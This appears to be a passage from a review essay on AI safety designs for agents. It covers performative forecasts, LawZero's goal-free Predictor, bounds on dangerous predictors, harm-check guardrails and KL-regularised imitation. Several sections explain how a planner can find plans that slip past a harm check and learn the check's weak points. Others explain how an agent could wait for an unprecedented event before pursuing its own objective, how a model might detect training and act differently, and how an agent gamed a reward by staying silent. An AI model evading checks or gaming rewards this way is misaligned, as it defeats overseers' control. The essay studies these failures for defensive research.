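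The score depends heavily on which variables the experimenter picks. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every system with fixed responses gets the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If the model pursues something the experimenter didn't measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure only on small problems, such as an agent crossing a grid of 40 squares beside a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

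Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its moves may fit all three goals. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Looking inside the system does not avoid the problem, because researchers still have to decide which examples count as having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore interpret a goal-directedness score as indicating how well a formal model fits a system.

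That would be a serious problem for any safety case that required certification that the system has no goals. Bengio and colleagues make a narrower case, in which they restrict what training may reward and define danger by a particular harm that designers name in advance.

### A forecast that ruins a bank

Suppose a regulator publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 30% chance of failing. At 50% or above, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Published forecasts of 30% and 99% would therefore both be accurate.

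Log loss is a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If the forecast is q and the true chance is p, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

Training that rewarded a low loss, measured after the forecast was published, would favour the forecast that ruins the bank. It would even favour an inaccurate forecast of 60% over an accurate one of 30%. The score favours whatever makes the outcome easiest to predict, regardless of what happens to the bank. If a forecast of 1% prompted a government rescue that cut the risk to 1%, that forecast would score as well as one of 99%.

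Changing the penalty does not remove the problem. Forecasters normally use strictly proper scoring rules, under which an honest forecast has the best expected score when forecasts don't affect events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that every such rule has cases where the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate once published, even when exactly one accurate forecast exists. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 50%, with an expected log loss of 0.69. A forecast of 96% leads to a true chance of about 87% and an expected loss of only 0.46. The paper also develops scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that can make this inaccuracy arbitrarily small.

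Researchers could also create this incentive by accident. If they train ten predictors on the same records, five might settle on 30% and five on 99%. If they then try each one on a similar bank and keep the predictor with the smallest average error, they will probably keep one that causes bank runs, though no predictor ever received a reward for causing them.

### Taking away the incentive

One remedy, proposed by Armstrong and O'Rorke in 2017, is a "counterfactual oracle" that predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, a subsystem occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle always computes the answer that would be best in that case. For the bank, that answer is 30%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that the incentive disappears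 because the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

Bengio and colleagues adopted counterfactual questions in their 2025 paper, but warned that any probability could look valid if the imagined situation contradicts the training data. They suggested asking a second copy of the system whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm, without letting the second copy change that answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the further problem that a prediction might still have indirect effects through other AI systems. It suggests imagining a world with no powerful AIs, which may be a poor guide to a world that has many.

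A counterfactual answer also omits the effect of publication, which the regulator needs to know. The 2026 design therefore treats publication as an action with effects to predict. The Predictor can answer that the bank has a 30% chance of failing if the regulator publishes 30%, and a 99% chance if the regulator publishes 99%. Training never rewards the Predictor based on which of the two happens. Researchers may add the outcome to the records for a later training run, but they may not use it to correct or select the current Predictor.

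The outer code then chooses between the two consistent forecasts by an audited rule, such as taking the one with less predicted harm. Under that rule, it would publish 30%. If no forecast is consistent, it can pick the one with the smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting true chance. For example, suppose staff avoid an aisle when the forecast chance that it will be busy is 50% or more, and crowd into it otherwise, so that the true chance is 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. Then every forecast is wrong by at least 30 points.

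The complete system therefore pursues a goal here, though one that people wrote down. The approach looks practical for one bank. With 20 banks that each have two consistent forecasts, there would be about a million combinations, and the code would probably need its own search to choose among them.

### Consequence invariance

Bengio and colleagues apply the ban on rewarding outcomes to the whole training process. No part of it, including the choice of which version to keep, may favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "disinterested".

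They also give a formal definition. Take any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and call it σ. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such swap and every question. The exact posterior passes this test, as they prove. A half-trained network almost certainly won't, so they require only that the training process treat Q and its swapped version alike.

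In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the marker to +10 could forecast 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. But swapping left and right doesn't change the prior, so an invariant predictor that forecasts 3/4 at +5 must forecast 1/4 at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10. Therefore, no invariant predictor can steer the marker to +10 from every starting point.

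It could still steer the marker to 0, because swapping the two sides leaves that target unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. For the bank, the formal condition may provide little protection, since failure and survival differ in countless other effects and no simple swap preserves the prior. The protection there comes from the plain ban on rewarding outcomes. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards outcomes also breaks the formal condition, but they leave for future work exactly how the ban and the condition are related. They also admit that the formal condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

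### The bound on dangerous predictors

Removing the incentive does not rule out bad luck, since training might produce a harmful predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if deploying it, with its guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of a named harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and going from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7.) They then group predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss, and prove that at every step of training

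P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Multiplied by | Dangerous share after | Chance that training ends here |
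|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | 1 per billion | 200 | 200 per billion | 30% |
| Lower loss | 0.4 per billion | 1,000 | 400 per billion | 70% |

Here R_shell is 1 per billion and C_bad is 1,000, so the bound is 1 in a million. The actual probability is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 400 = 340 per billion, which is lower because the bound combines the worst figures from different bands. If training multiplied the share by a billion instead, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing.

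The proof is little more than this averaging, and Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is simple algebra once the limit on C_bad is granted. Their case depends on both numbers being small. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, and the Predictor would have to miss the danger at 100 critical points for each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

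That number is tiny almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause, because the same weights produce every answer. If 1 predictor in 1,000 had learned to mistake growing dependence for friendship, it might make all 10,000 errors together, and the share would be about 1 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but without that assumption the tiny number is not evidence that R_shell is small.

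An appendix breaks the bound for a single band into parts:

dangerous share ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

- K measures how far the information that training uses, such as gradients, happens to point towards dangerous predictors.
- K₀ measures how far the random starting weights favour them.
- N is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm.
- d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer.
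- Ψ measures how fast dangerous predictors become rarer as d grows.

Because d is enormous, the last term should dominate unless Ψ is tiny. A common cause can make Ψ tiny. If d is a trillion and Ψ is one hundred-billionth, dΨ is only 10, and the bound is about 1 in 22,000 even if the other terms are zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

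The wider safety case needs several assumptions besides small values for C_bad and R_shell:

- Nobody has chosen the training data or the prior to steer the result.
- The exact posterior is the only predictor with zero loss.
- Training gives enough weight to questions about harm.
- An ideal predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail, even after many answers whose small risks add up.
- The harm requires coordination, so one wrong answer cannot cause it.

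The theorem also defines safety relative to the posterior, so if the records contain no sign of some hazard, a Predictor could satisfy the theorem and still cause the harm. The guarantee covers a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open what happens when several interact.

### Objections and replies

A learned optimizer inside the network is the most obvious shared cause of coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimizer would still have to produce a particular pattern of wrong harm estimates. They argue that this pattern is rare among predictors with the same loss and that training never rewards it. They add that an exact posterior could include hypotheses about malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent, and that giving weight to those hypotheses would raise its estimates of harm.

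The second part of the reply is convincing for an exact posterior. The first is weaker, because a pattern that is rare among all possible tables of answers need not be rare among networks, where one small mechanism can coordinate thousands of answers. Predicting people and chess players well may also require something like internal planning. If so, training would favour networks that contain a search, and a fault in how the network uses that search could raise C_bad. Such a fault would still be quite different from a search that works towards harm, which the training signal does not favour.

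A related problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, is that a network's answers need not reflect everything it has represented internally. To address this, Bengio and colleagues rely on the hypotheses the Explainer states. Training penalizes inconsistencies between the probabilities of those hypotheses and the answer, so an explanation that only sounds good should raise the loss. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might hold information that never appears in any statement. For the rest, they fall back on the bound, since hidden knowledge becomes dangerous in their sense only if it leads to coordinated errors about harm.

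Exact posteriors are also impossible to compute for anything as large as the world. Bengio and colleagues answer that approximation makes a predictor less accurate but does not give it a reason to steer events. They assume that with more computing power the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions people actually ask, so cases where it is very confident and the posterior does not justify high confidence become vanishingly rare. The Predictor can still give badly overconfident answers to unusual questions. Their argument works well against the claim that approximation creates goals, but it does not establish how large the errors will be with any practical amount of computing power.

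Another objection is commercial, since a system that can't run experiments, search databases or use tools may lose out to one that can. Bengio and colleagues would let the outer code do these things, but any learned part that chooses a tool would have to be judged by whether it improves the prediction, not by its effect on the world. If the Predictor itself were trained through such interaction, the safety argument would no longer apply to it.

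### Tests that remain to be done

Nobody has measured C_bad or R_shell for a real system, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Sampling would be hard because a network with random weights almost never has a low loss, so very few samples would fall in the low-loss bands, which matter most. Finding dangerous predictors within a band could show that R_shell is too large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

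LawZero described experiments when it released the paper but reported no results. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have tested the bound. Some of the proposed checks don't need an advanced system. Researchers could ask about the same claim as a fact and as somebody's opinion, reword or translate the question, and see whether the answers stay consistent. They could also label a harmless kind of coordinated error as "dangerous" and test whether gradients help to identify the networks that make it. If gradients do help, K is large, at least for that kind of error.

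The bank example would make a good test of consequence invariance. Researchers could train several hundred small predictors in a simulated economy where forecasts affect depositors. Half would learn only from fixed records, and half would also receive a reward for low error after publication. With the outer code's preference for safer forecasts switched off, the second group should drift towards 99%, while the first should answer correctly about both forecasts without tending to steer towards either. If the first group drifted too, something other than an explicit reward would be causing it, which would cast doubt on the case for a small C_bad.

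## Can a goal-free predictor keep a planner safe?

Even if those tests go well and LawZero builds an honest Predictor with no goals, other AI systems would still have goals. Bengio therefore wants to use the Predictor as a harm check that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. An agent with such a check follows the same rule as LeCun's planner with a hard guardrail.

### The rule both designs share

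In both designs, the system should

choose the plan a with the lowest T(a), provided that H(a) ≤ C.

T(a) is the plan's predicted task cost, H(a) is its estimated probability of harm, and C is a limit that people set. With the collision limit of 0.01 from the warehouse example, the robot takes the outer route, whether LeCun or Bengio designed it. The designs differ in where H comes from:

| | LeCun's planner | Agent with Bengio's harm check |
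|---|---|---|
| What estimates harm | A written guardrail, applied to the states the world model predicts | The Predictor, which answers a question about harm in ordinary language |
| How the estimator learns | The world model learns to predict recordings, and people write the guardrail | The Predictor learns to approximate the posterior, and training never rewards the effects of its answers |
| Whether the planner can influence it | The planner searches through the world model's predictions, and its experience later retrains that model | The agent decides which plans the Predictor judges, and its actions may appear in the data for a later version |
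| What happens when it is unsure | The designers decide whether to use the average risk or the worst case | The estimate should move away from 0 and 1, which will often block the plan |

LeCun's planner gets T and H from the same world model, so one mistake can distort both. If the model overlooks a person lying in the aisle, the aisle looks both fast and safe. A separate Predictor might not make the same mistake. Bengio's planned "agentic Scientist AI" would lose some of this advantage, because one network would estimate both the chance of success and the chance of harm.

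### A cautious choice among theories

An honest estimate of harm can still be too low, because the evidence may fit several theories that disagree about the danger. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and the others might outvote that member. If the committee uses the highest estimate any member gives, the true probability of harm can't exceed it.

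In practice some theories are more plausible than others, and anyone can invent a far-fetched theory in which an action is deadly. The method therefore takes each theory's posterior into account. Suppose the robot has three theories about the direct aisle:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm in the aisle | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aisle is quiet | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Staff are on a break there | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
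| The floor is wet and the robot will skid | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.0084, which is within a limit of 0.01. A more cautious rule is to take the theory with the largest product, here the staff break, and use its estimate of 0.05, which rules out the aisle. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. They don't say how much data is enough, and the proof requires independent observations from a fixed source, which an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not provide.

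They also give a rule that works without independent observations. It ranks the theories by plausibility, makes a shortlist and uses the highest estimate on it. A theory joins the shortlist if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it).

With α at 0.5, only the quiet aisle makes the shortlist, and the estimate is 0.001. At 0.05 the staff break joins it, and at 0.005 the wet floor does too, which raises the estimate to 0.30. The guarantee is that if

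α < δ × the prior probability of the true theory,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the shortlist's highest estimate, for any action at any time.

The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers and that the system can compute the posteriors. Both conditions are hard to meet in a setting as complicated as a building full of people. Faulty records of harm are another problem. Suppose the agent can disable the sensor that records collisions. The theories "a collision happened" and "the sensor recorded a collision" predict the same data until somebody tampers with the sensor, so earlier data can't separate them. With a small enough α, the shortlist will probably include both. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the check could block the first attempt.

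Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and prefers high rewards, but a reward above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about which options give high rewards. Each guardrail forbids options whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds the limit C.

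For a 95% guarantee in this game, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the shortlist rule led to few explosions, but it rejected almost every option, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions at a risk limit of 0.1, because an agent that makes 25 choices, each with a 10% risk, has about a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

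With a large α, the shortlist rule usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of exploding, even though its estimates across all options were often too high. A guardrail can therefore look cautious on average and still underestimate the risk of the most dangerous actions.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined the harm check as a comparison between releasing an answer and withholding it. Applied to an agent's action a, the rule is

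block a if (log-odds of harm with a) − (log-odds of harm without a) ≥ L,

where L is the limit. In log-odds, going from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 counts as much as going from 1% to about 9%, since both multiply the odds by ten. The check is therefore strict about actions that make a remote catastrophe more likely, and it doesn't block an action because of dangers that exist anyway.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison protects people only if doing nothing is reasonably safe. Suppose a robot with a heavy load is halfway up a ramp, where stopping has a 5% chance of hurting someone and driving on has an 8% chance. A strict check makes it stop, though backing down slowly might be much safer than either. An agent therefore needs a safe fallback action, which Bengio and colleagues do not design.

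Small increases in risk can also add up over many actions. Suppose the designers allow the log-odds of harm to rise by a total of 0.7, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 2%, and the agent takes 1,000 actions. If the increases are additive, each action can add no more than 0.0007 on average, which would raise a 1% chance of harm to 1.0007%. A learned predictor is unlikely to be that precise. Bengio and colleagues suggest a fixed limit per release or a risk budget that the system uses up as it acts, but the designers would first have to work out how the risks combine.

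### A million plans against one check

A planner can turn a rare error in the harm check into a likely one. Suppose it considers a million harmful plans and the check misses 1 in 10,000 of them. Then 100 harmful plans pass, and the planner picks the highest-scoring plan that passed. Harmful plans often score well because they skip precautions that take time. The table assumes that each missed plan independently has a 5% chance of beating the best safe plan.

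| Harmful plans considered | Expected number that pass | Chance that the planner picks a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% |

To keep the chance below 1% with a million harmful plans, the check could miss only about 1 in 5 million.

As with the earlier limit on collision risk, tests on random plans would miss the problem. They would correctly show that the check catches 99.99% of harmful plans, but the planner acts only on the top-ranked plan, and a harmful plan can be chosen only if the check misjudged it. Bengio and colleagues argue that badly overconfident answers become vanishingly rare, but even if only a hundred answers in a million are wrong, the planner could still choose a plan that the check misjudged.

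Current checks are much less accurate than the one in this example. *OSGuard* (2026) tests models that judge whether an agent's actions on a computer are safe. A guardrail that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 60.2% of the actions correctly, and DeAction, a specialized guardrail that used the same model, reached 58%. These figures count false alarms as well as misses, and newer models may do better, but both figures are far below 99.99%.

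For some rules, a perfect check is impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the rule. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't give an error rate, so it leaves open whether a guard could be good enough in practice.

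Designers can make the check more cautious by lowering C, the risk limit. If the check gave a harmful plan a risk of 0.008 under a limit of 0.01, lowering the limit to 0.001 would stop that plan, along with many safe ones. But no practical limit would help if the check classified a person under a blanket as a heap of cloth with high confidence. The shortlist of theories can catch some of these confident errors, because a plan passes only if its risk is within the limit under every theory on the list.

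Another option is to limit the search. If the check judges only the planner's final choice, and the planner can't predict the check's errors, a harmful choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. With ten attempts per task, the chance that a harmful choice passes is at most 1 in 1,000. If the planner can keep proposing harmful plans until one passes, one eventually will. Checking only the final choice is awkward for LeCun, because the advantage of his guardrail is that it works inside the search and leads the robot to the best plan that obeys it. To work there, the guardrail has to reject every harmful plan that the search might otherwise choose.

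Designers can also try to keep the planner from learning the check's weaknesses. A planner that uses gradients, as LeCun prefers, could use those of the harm estimate to find plans that only look safe, so designers could withhold these gradients and return just a yes or no. But an agent that trains with the check in place can learn what gets past it even from those answers. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024. Bengio's idea of training the agent and its check together is meant to address it, but remains a proposal.

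Consequence invariance protects against collusion. A Predictor without goals has no reason to help an agent get past the check, which is a real advantage over a guard that might. But a planner could still get an unsafe plan past the check if the Predictor makes a mistake. The July 2026 safety argument excludes queries designed to fool the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues do expect some resistance to them, because the system would record a note saying "this plan is safe" as something the agent wrote, not as a fact or an instruction.

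### Why staying close to a predictor may not restrain an agent

Designers can also restrain an agent by using a predictor of what a trusted person would do and penalizing the agent for departing from its predictions. Developers of language models do something similar when they fine-tune with reinforcement learning and penalize the KL divergence from the original text predictor. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this restraint can fail when the predictor is carefully Bayesian.

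Suppose trusted drivers never steer the robot through the fire door. A month of observations can't rule it out, so a predictor trained on them gives the fire door a probability of 1%. An agent that uses the door diverges from the predictor by ln 100, about 4.6 nats, which a limit of 5 nats allows. Its divergence from the real drivers is infinite, because their probability of using the door is zero. Each repeat adds less divergence from the predictor, because once the robot has used the fire door a few times, the predictor assigns a higher probability to its doing so again.

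Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealized predictor that considers every computable theory and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any theory of how the drivers behave, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event, such as the warehouse's first flood, and then pursues the agent's objective almost perfectly. Both theories fit all data from before the flood equally well, so the second gets less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second theory gets at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that waits for the flood and then pursues its objective can therefore keep its total KL divergence from the predictor to about 14 nats, however long it continues.

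More training data hardly helps. It makes unprecedented events harder to describe, which raises the penalty for the switch, but this effect grows extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Over a whole conversation, it could diverge from Mixtral's ordinary predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and the scorer gave empty replies a neutral 0.5. It used much of the permitted divergence early on, and staying silent after that added little more. When comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

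A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that proportion of real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour the predictor hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test whether dangerous, near-optimal plans are simple enough to exploit in the same way.

When a predictor is used to check for harm, keeping unlikely theories therefore makes the check stricter, because even a small probability that an action is deadly raises the estimate of harm. Keeping them has the opposite effect when the predictor is used as an imitator, where a small probability that drivers use the fire door allows the agent to use it.

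Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that uses a shortlist of theories, like the one for harm. It gives each action the lowest probability that any theory on the list assigns, instead of the highest. If one theory gives left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks a person for help. As long as the true theory of the drivers is on the shortlist, an action they would never take gets a probability of zero. The chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit what a superhuman planner can achieve.

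### Steering back to safety

A moving robot may not have time to ask for help, and refusing to act can cause an accident. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 IASEAI conference on AI safety, adapts a method from control engineering called a safety filter. A monitor checks each action the agent proposes, and a fallback policy takes over when the action would make failure unavoidable.

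Let m(s) be the distance to failure in state s, such as the number of metres to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a failure. The safety value of a state is

V(s) = the highest, over all policies, of the lowest m reached from s onwards.

If V is at least 0, the agent can still stay safe. Suppose a robot needs 3 metres to stop and is driving straight at a rack 5 metres away. It can stop with 2 metres to spare, so V is 2. If its next move takes it to 2.5 metres from the rack at the same speed, V falls to −0.5. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow this move because the robot hasn't hit anything yet, even though the robot could no longer stop in time.

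Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes to train ReGuard, a small language model that estimates this value and chooses recovery actions. In a driving simulation where ReGuard did all the steering, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trials. A version that received exact positions instead of a text description succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

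When guarding three language models, ReGuard also brought more cars safely to the goal than the other guardrails. A guard that stopped the car when it detected danger had the fewest failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation. It brought no more cars to the goal than the models did alone. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and flagged danger too late.

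In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver that listened only to urgent advice. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so ReGuard mainly had to persuade the driver. In a shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, and GPT-4o did the same without special training.

These results show that recovery can work better than refusal, but ReGuard is far from reliable. In the driving test, its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions that its own fallback could not recover from. The method also needs a simulator that reports harm accurately, and the definition of safety stays fixed after training.

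Bengio would also object to using ReGuard to judge harm, because its training rewarded outcomes. In the advice test, it learned to influence the simulated driver, for example by stressing the danger of an obstacle and putting the action it recommended in capitals. Such influence may be useful in a car, but consequence invariance is meant to keep it out of the Predictor. In a combined system, a recovery policy could propose a way out, and the Predictor could estimate the harm from that proposal, from stopping and from the agent's original action. This would fill the gap in the July 2026 design, though the Predictor would have to answer in time.

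### How far LawZero has come

In November 2026, Be Giant reported that the Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini, and that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. On its research page that month, LawZero still said it expects to provide guardrails for agents, and none of the papers listed there tested a Predictor guarding an agent.

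In a related paper, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion weights and asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training. Its behaviour in training would then be a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use.

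A demonstration on typical agent actions would show how often LawZero's guard misjudges those actions. To learn whether the guard can restrain a strong planner, LawZero would also have to let such a planner search for plans that get past the guard, and count the harmful plans the planner chooses as the search grows.
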